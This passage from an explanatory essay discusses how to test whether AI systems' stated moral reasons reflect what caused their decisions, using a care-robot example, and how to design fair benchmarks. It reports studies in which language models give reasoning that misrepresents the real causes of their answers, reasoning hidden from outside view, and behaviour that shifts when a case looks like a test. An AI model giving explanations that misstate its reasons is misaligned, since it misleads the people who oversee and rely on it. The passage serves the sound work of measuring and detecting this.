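If the Andersons' robot prints its comparison of the duties and the clause that determined its choice, the daughter is reading the computation that produced the alert, rather than a reason composed afterwards. She could confirm this by deleting the clause and running the program again.

The trace can still mislead her if the numbers come from an unreliable source. Suppose a developer uses a neural network instead of the physician to estimate how much harm a missed dose could cause, and trains it on ward records in which most emergencies happened at night. At ten in the evening, the network predicts serious harm because it is night. The principle works as designed, and the trace correctly shows that notifying scored higher on preventing harm. The daughter will reasonably but wrongly conclude that something about her father's condition caused the alert.

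So the trace is a faithful account of the rules, but it doesn't explain the inputs. Checking the inputs requires testing the network itself, preferably with an explanation method that has already done well on cases with known answers.

A language model's justification is less reliable, because nothing in the program requires the verdict to depend on it. If the model gives its verdict first, the justification comes too late to influence it, and the model could probably have written a decent one for the opposite verdict. If it reasons first, the reasoning can influence the verdict, since each word the model produces depends on the words before it. But those words also include the original description, and the darkness in it can influence the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

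### Changing the fact that a reason cites

If a fact influenced a verdict, changing the fact should sometimes change the verdict. Suppose a model decides whether the robot should notify the doctor, and in 200 cases its justification cites whether the man has consented to staff telling the doctor about missed doses. A tester reverses only that fact in each case and asks again. The verdict changes in 60 of the 200 cases.

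She can't credit all 60 to consent, because some verdicts might have changed after any edit, or just from running the model twice. As a control, she returns to the original cases and changes something irrelevant, such as the colour of the man's cup. This changes 20 verdicts. The effect of consent is therefore:

60/200 − 20/200 = 30% − 10% = 20 percentage points

These figures are invented, but they are precise enough to be useful. For example, if 12 of the verdicts changed under both edits, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 13 to 27 points, so chance would be a poor explanation.

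The result shows that consent matters to the model. It doesn't yet show that the justifications are informative, because consent might matter just as much when the model doesn't mention it. The tester should therefore make the same edits in cases where the justification leaves consent out. Two models with identical results so far could then turn out to be very different:

| Model and cases | Verdicts changed by consent edit | Verdicts changed by irrelevant edit | Difference |
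|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, cites consent | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 points |
| Model A, doesn't cite it | 24 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 2 points |
| Model B, cites consent | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 points |
| Model B, doesn't cite it | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 points |

Model A mentions consent mainly when consent affects its verdict. Model B's verdicts depend on consent to the same extent whether or not it mentions consent, so a nurse can't use those mentions to judge whether consent affected a verdict.

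The 140 cases where the verdict stayed the same don't prove that the model was wrong to cite consent. If the man hadn't agreed and the medicine was also optional, either fact might have been enough to make the robot wait. The tester would have to change both to see an effect. She should also check the direction of each change in verdict. If his agreement makes the model switch from notifying to waiting, consent influences the model, but probably not as described in its justification.

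Editing a case so that only one thing changes is hard. A man who lets staff talk to his doctor may also seem more trusting or less independent, and the model could be reacting to those traits instead. A clumsy edit may also make the case look like a test, which can itself change a model's behaviour.

Editing the case shows whether a fact mattered, but not whether the written reasoning influenced the verdict. To test the reasoning, a tester can stop the model before its verdict, change "he has not agreed" to "he has agreed" in the text it has written so far, and let it continue. If such edits almost never change the verdict, the edited sentence has little influence on it.

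### How faithful recent models are

Much of the evidence about recent models comes from outside ethics. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential studies. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could write fluent step-by-step explanations that misrepresented what had caused their answers. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, also routinely gave reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

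More capable models are not necessarily more likely to give their real reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which faithfulness fell as models became more capable.

A model's measured faithfulness depends on the test, so no single percentage can describe it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how testers deliver cues meant to influence a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging, concluding that models' explanations of their own answers help predict what they will do. These findings are compatible, because an explanation could leave out a planted cue and still help someone predict how the model will respond to ordinary changes in a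 case.

There is also some evidence that written reasoning affects moral answers. MINT Lab describes a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which asking a model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on moral scenarios by 4%, while prompting it to consider hypothetical alternatives raised accuracy by 9% to 16%. The written reasoning must have influenced the verdicts to change their accuracy, but reasoning that influences a verdict can still omit its main cause.

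Outsiders increasingly can't see a model's reasoning. When Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models, GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries, which may not match the original. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well people can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Without access to the reasoning, a hospital can still change the facts of a case and check whether the verdict changes.

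### Stated reasons in moral cases

Some studies published since Snoswell and colleagues' survey come closer to testing whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its moral verdict. But most of them compare those reasons with the model's choices, or with other reasons it has given, rather than testing what caused the verdict.

Kasat and colleagues collected over 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They used another language model to sort the reasoning into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. The models used much the same lofty style whether the dilemma concerned a runaway trolley or a broken promise.

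Reasons and choices were mostly consistent, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models often gave high-minded reasons alongside choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage, a pattern they call moral decoupling. The care robot, for example, might write a paragraph on human dignity and then decide to obey the schedule.

The measure is questionable because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. A perfect association would not prove faithfulness either, since a model that always produces a made-up reason to fit its choice would score 1.

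Henselmans and colleagues compared models' reasoning before a verdict with their justification after it, on 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferred action. A judging model identified the main type of argument in each text, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. Depending on the model, the two texts used the same type in only 58% to 80% of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications.

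Part of the mismatch may come from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did all the sorting. A text that weighs the patient's comfort against his independence could plausibly count as an argument from values or from consequences. Having the judge sort the same text twice would be a control, much like the irrelevant edit in the consent example.

Another team also found the shift towards consequences, which makes it more credible. According to MINT Lab, Samway and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. Duties featured more in the models' reasoning before the verdict, and outcomes featured more in their explanations afterwards. A tester who read only the robot's final explanation could therefore wrongly conclude that the robot mainly weighs benefits and harms.

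*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes closer to the test with edited facts. It includes pairs of Moral Machine scenarios that differ only in who the potential victims are. To find out which changes tend to go with highly misleading explanations, it calculates a relative risk:

relative risk = P(highly misleading, if the feature changed) ÷ P(highly misleading, if it didn't)

For the Moral Machine, the paper compares whole dimensions, such as humans against pets, instead of single features. The calculation could also show a tester of the care robot where to look for a hidden influence. If explanations were highly misleading in 12% of pairs where the time of day changed and 3% of the other pairs, the relative risk would be 4, and the tester would have good reason to investigate whether darkness was influencing the robot. The paper also reports that inconsistency in the models' answers doesn't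 account for most of the unfaithfulness it found.

### Whether the model could be weighing anything

A justification often presents a choice as the result of weighing one value against another. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' choices were compatible with such weighing by looking for cycles like the one in the care home's majority votes. A model that judges disloyalty worse than desecration, desecration worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty can't be choosing by how bad each one is.

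Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't have to repeat the questions.

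In 36 of the 60 sets, the models' leanings fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, in which the model had to favour the worse violation in each pair with a probability of at least 90%. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those 8. Only 13 sets fitted the pattern of a model that holds several rankings and switches between them, which could be appropriate for a system that serves people with different values.

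The models' answers clearly have some structure, because 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and a program that chose at random within each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts (7! ÷ 2²¹).

However, the structure may not be moral. Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be small, since two neighbouring principles trading places counts as a change, but others were drastic. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and second from last after it. As with the Moral Machine cases, if the pairs followed a fixed order, a preference for one position could be enough to produce a tidy ranking, and swapping the options would reverse it.

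Averaging each model's answers hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled them, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. This resembled the ranking most people give. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match any of the sets of answers it came from.

These models answered without writing any reasoning first, so they might do better if they could deliberate, although *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only a little more stable. A consistent ranking wouldn't prove competence, because a process with no moral content could produce one. But if a robot writes that preventing pain outweighs privacy, and reaches the opposite verdict when someone swaps the options, the stated weighing can't explain both verdicts.

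### Reasons as commitments

There is a case for caring less about whether a system's stated reasons caused its decision. Henselmans and colleagues start from an idea associated with the political philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Rainer Forst, that justifying a controversial decision means taking responsibility for it, stating reasons and letting others challenge them. Even if a judge privately decided a case on a hunch, her written judgment still matters because the losing side can appeal against it and later courts can hold her to it.

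The daughter could likewise challenge the care robot's stated reason without knowing what happened inside the network. If it states that it notified the doctor because the man would be in severe pain within the hour, she can check the chart. She can also argue that a competent adult is entitled to be in pain if he chooses.

Henselmans and colleagues turned this idea into a test. A judging model identifies the type of argument a model has used and generates the critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one question might be how likely the pain is. The model generates answers, and two judging models score whether its claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, but only about 18% of the defences failed, so two judges who failed that many at random would agree about 70% of the time.

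Most models defended their positions well, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed in about half of their defences. It was rare for any model to contradict or abandon its position outright. In weak defences, models more often hedged a claim after it was challenged. Henselmans and colleagues accept that hedging can be a virtue when a model is answering someone affected by its decision, since a good adviser should sometimes concede a point.

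Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, that an imitation of moral reasoning collapses under questioning, fails for this set of dilemmas. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the weaker form, because a robot that reacted to darkness could still give an excellent defence of notifying a doctor about severe pain. The researchers themselves cite evidence that leading models out-argue expert human debaters, and report that the same models fail tests of coherence when they have to act.

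Snoswell and colleagues suggest making the accountability view more demanding by adding the condition that a justification is valuable only if the system would treat the considerations it expresses as equally binding in similar cases. A reason could meet this condition without having caused the original verdict, as long as it constrains later ones. The care home can check by collecting later refusals in which severe pain is equally close and counting how often the robot notifies the doctor. If the robot does so at ten in the evening but not at noon, it is not treating its stated reason as equally binding.

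How much the cause matters depends on what someone wants to do with the reason. The daughter can contest the alert, and the home can hold the supplier to the stated policy, without knowing the cause. But the engineer needs to know it to repair the robot. If she believes the explanation, she will adjust how the robot estimates pain and leave the light sensor as it is.

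## How a fair comparison could be designed

Suppose the assisted-living home has to choose between three care robots. Robot A follows written rules and prints the rule it applied. Robot B uses a neural network that learned from rewards, and comes with a feature attribution chart for each decision. Robot C runs on a language model that writes out its reasons. A's supplier offers a proof, B's offers a score from a simulated ward, and C's offers a high mark on written dilemmas. The home can't compare these results, so it needs a test it can give all three robots.

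### Lessons from existing benchmarks

Research on language models shows how such a test can go wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored what it was meant to measure.

| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
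| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer and reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 that were reviewed twice. But a small error in the 16.0% would hardly change the finding that most developers ranked models without checking whether chance could explain the differences.

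If two ethics benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order, and that order should differ from the ranking on a test of general knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 48 benchmarks. They found that rankings on the ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another.

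The answer format also mattered. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and willingness to decline harmful requests, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations may simply mean a concept has several parts. Even so, the home should score all three robots in the same format and check separately whether each can hear a refusal and find the right room.

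### The claim and the use

The home first has to write down what it wants the result to show. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a system that solves mathematics olympiad problems. People may conclude that it reasons like an expert mathematician, but such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which the problems don't test. The advice summarises a framework from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) for working out what evidence would support each claim. Stronger claims need more evidence, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) also stresses.

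*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers the template "the [amount] of a [concept] in a [population] of [instances]". For the robots, this could be the share of actions that are unacceptable when competent residents of this home refuse medication. The result could be used to pick one robot for a six-month trial with a nurse always on call.

This claim does not cover residents with dementia or a home with no night staff. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a measurement valid in one context may not be valid in another, so the home would have to check again before using the result elsewhere. The claim also covers only moral performance, not moral competence.

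### Who decides what is acceptable

Where the home has a written policy, testers can score compliance with it. For other cases, they need a range of acceptable actions, following the standard of reasonableness that Snoswell and colleagues propose.

Wallach and colleagues borrow a method from social science that separates the definition of a concept from the tools that measure it. Residents, relatives and nurses can then argue about what should count as pressuring a patient without having to understand the scoring program. Once they agree that a third reminder within an hour is pressure, engineers can write a program that counts reminders.

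The home could ask a panel of residents, relatives, nurses and a doctor to sort the possible actions in each case into acceptable and unacceptable. Residents should make up a large share of the panel, because the robot will nag them. The panel has to finish before any robot takes the test, or its members may change which actions count as acceptable to suit a robot they like. If the panel can't agree on any limits for a case, testers can leave the action unscored and still examine the robot's reasons and consistency.

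### The same evening for three machines

The three robots take different kinds of input. A needs facts such as "competent: yes", B needs a list of numbers, and C needs text. Dennis and colleagues want test cases that testers can translate for very different systems, but in translating them, testers can end up making much of the moral judgment themselves. If a tester writes "he is refusing because yesterday's tablet made him sick" for C, and A has no field for side effects, C gets information that A doesn't.

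One solution is to record every case as raw data: the medicine schedule, the sensor readings and a transcript of what people said over several hours. Each supplier must then provide the software that turns this record into input for its robot. If the software drops the remark about yesterday's tablet, that counts as the robot's mistake, as it would on the ward.

Testers should then rerun the same cases with the relevant facts already picked out. If A acts unacceptably in 12% of cases with the raw record but 3% with the prepared facts, most of its failures come from failing to identify the relevant facts, and better rules wouldn't fix them.

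### Choosing the cases and hiding them

The test needs three kinds of case, and testers should report the results for each kind separately:

- **Routine refusals**, which testers draw at random from the home's own records. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so partly.
- **Hard cases**, which the panel and the testers write. Kasat and colleagues suggest cases in which the most impressive moral language points to the wrong action. For example, a robot could write movingly about a man's autonomy and accept his "no", although he was answering a question about the television.
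- **Cases where nothing moral is at stake**, such as a resident who turns down a biscuit. A robot that alerts the doctor about biscuits has learned to react to the word "no".

Harmless cases are easy to leave out of a test, but without them a robot could score well by raising the alarm every time. Desai and colleagues found that models better at declining harmful requests tended to be worse at fulfilling harmless ones.

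Suppliers can have a hundred sample cases to practise on, but the testers should keep the rest secret. The American standards agency NIST has begun testing models on hidden data in a sealed environment, though it is starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). If C's model runs on its supplier's computers, the home should treat the secret cases as used and write new ones for the next round.

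### Scoring actions, reasons and consistency

To evaluate actions, testers need to measure both failure rate and coverage. The failure rate is the share of cases in which the robot acts outside the acceptable range. Coverage is the share of cases it handles acceptably without asking a nurse to take over the decision. Testers need both measures because a robot that hands over every decision has no failures but zero coverage.

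Reasons are harder to compare because A prints a rule, B draws a chart and C writes a paragraph. Testers can put all three into a common form by listing ten facts about a case and marking which ones each explanation presents as important. For B's chart, the supplier has to say in advance how long a bar must be for a fact to count as important. The changed-fact test then shows which facts affected the action.

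Testers should work out an explanation's accuracy separately for the facts that mattered and the facts that didn't, then average the two. Counting correct marks would be too generous, because if only two of the ten facts mattered, an explanation that marked none of the ten would be right about eight. With the average, it would score 50%, from 0% on the facts that mattered and 100% on the rest.

An explanation can be faithful even when the reason it reports is a bad one. If B's chart correctly shows that darkness triggered the alert, B gets full marks for faithfulness, and the panel should separately record that darkness is no reason to call a doctor.

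To measure consistency, testers count how often the robot acts the same way in pairs of cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) distinguishes this kind of measure from the quality of a judgement. In its experiments, training made language models more decisive but also more pliable. The test also needs pairs in which a relevant fact changes and the action should change too.

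There is no established measure of moral competence to check the new test against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has the same problem with other properties of AI systems and omits this kind of check. But testers can first try the test on deliberately bad robots, such as one that always notifies the doctor and one that notifies her only after dark. If either scores well, the testers have to fix the test before using it on A, B and C.

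### Testable levels of transparency

The home will also want to know who can get an explanation, and of what. The engineering association IEEE has a standard for this, IEEE 7001-2021. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For robots, the levels for two of the groups are roughly as follows:

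| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
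| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor checks whether a robot has the feature that a level requires. This makes a vague ideal testable, but a robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so providing a manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and want assessors to report the level for every group.

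Robot C could easily produce answers for levels 3 and 4, whether or not they were true. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, but an assessor can't tell whether an answer is honest just by seeing that the robot gives one. The home therefore also needs the faithfulness score.

Level 4 helps with this because its answers are predictions. In one of the draft's examples, a user asks, "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" A tester can ask each robot that question, then stage the situation and see whether the robot does what it said it would do.

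### How many cases are enough

Suppose robot A gets through 300 routine cases without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If there are no failures in 300 cases, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, which they can estimate by dividing 3 by the number of cases. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6%. In a home with 20 refusals a day, even a 1% rate would mean a failure about every five days.

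Comparing two robots takes many more cases. Suppose B really fails in 5% of cases and C in 3%. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If each robot faces its own random set of cases, the number needed per robot is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

With three robots there are three comparisons to make, and a simple correction for this raises the figure to about 2,000.

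Giving both robots the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed. If B and C fail together in 2% of cases, B alone in 3% and C alone in 1%, about 780 shared cases are enough for that one comparison. At two minutes a case, each panel member would spend 26 hours on 780 cases, compared with 50 hours on 1,500.

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 successes came from 30 situations, each in ten versions with different names and room numbers. If a robot always does the same thing in all ten, the testers have really run only 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. When the versions are similar but not identical in their effect, a standard formula estimates how many independent cases they are worth:

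effective number = number of cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions per situation and r is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, so the bound is roughly 5%. Comparing B and C would require about 8,300 cases per robot instead of 1,500.

This is a danger with large test sets. Snoswell and colleagues found one with over 97,000 versions of the trolley problem, which can give a very precise estimate of how a model handles trolley problems but very little information about anything else. The paired cases for the consistency score are near-duplicates too, so testers should count only one case from each pair towards the failure rate. Running C ten times on one case shows how much its answers vary, but the ten runs still count as one case.

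More sophisticated statistics can make better use of the data, though they can't make up for a shortage of different situations. In a report published in February 2026, NIST evaluated 22 language models with generalised linear mixed models, which can account for some cases being harder than others. It found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Who runs it and what they publish

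An outside team with no stake in the result, such as a university group or a testing laboratory, should run the test. The three suppliers are not neutral, and the home's managers may not be either if they have already announced which robot they want. The team should write down the scoring rules before it sees any answers.

Anyone designing such a test will find little official guidance. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, interpret its results or test AI agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies but also left out tests of agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own assessments, including of agents, and was asking for comments on it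 in August.

The team should record the exact version and settings of each robot, since a later update could make the result obsolete. It should also publish the results case by case, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends for AI benchmarks. Doing so in full would reveal cases that need to stay secret, so a reasonable compromise is to publish each result with a code and a category, and to release the case once the team stops using it. A relative could then see that most of C's failures involved residents who were hard of hearing.

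### The trouble with a total score

The home's managers will probably ask for a single number. Suppose that all three robots have an acceptable failure rate, and that their other scores are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Robot | Consistency | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B (rewards) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C (language model) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

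A total requires a weight for each column. The winner in each row below depends entirely on those weights:

| Weights for consistency, coverage and faithfulness | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | A |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 | C |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.785 | 0.805 | 0.775 | B |

Every supplier can therefore truthfully advertise its robot as the best. Choosing equal weights isn't neutral either, since it assumes that a nurse would trade a point of faithfulness for a point of coverage. The total also doesn't show that A leaves 60% of refusals to the nurses, while C handles nearly all of them but gives explanations nobody should rely on.

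A total score is still useful to a manager who has to choose one system to buy. It also gives developers a clear target, and shared targets have worked before. Dennis and colleagues credit ImageNet (a collection of labelled pictures) and a library of problems for theorem-proving programs with considerable advances in AI. The parts of a total don't have to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five distinct signs that need not correlate with one another.

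But a developer who wants a high total score will improve whatever is easiest to improve. If coverage has a weight of 0.6, C's supplier has little reason to work on faithfulness. The home can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum on each score, regardless of the others, choosing the weights before the test, and publishing the separate scores with the total.

The comparison should also check how easily a change in the weights changes the winner. If consistency and faithfulness share the remaining weight equally, A beats C when coverage has a weight below about 0.44, and C beats A above that. Nobody can defend choosing 0.43 over 0.45, or the reverse, on principle, so managers whose preferred weight is near 0.44 would do better to ask the nurses how many refusals they have time to handle themselves.
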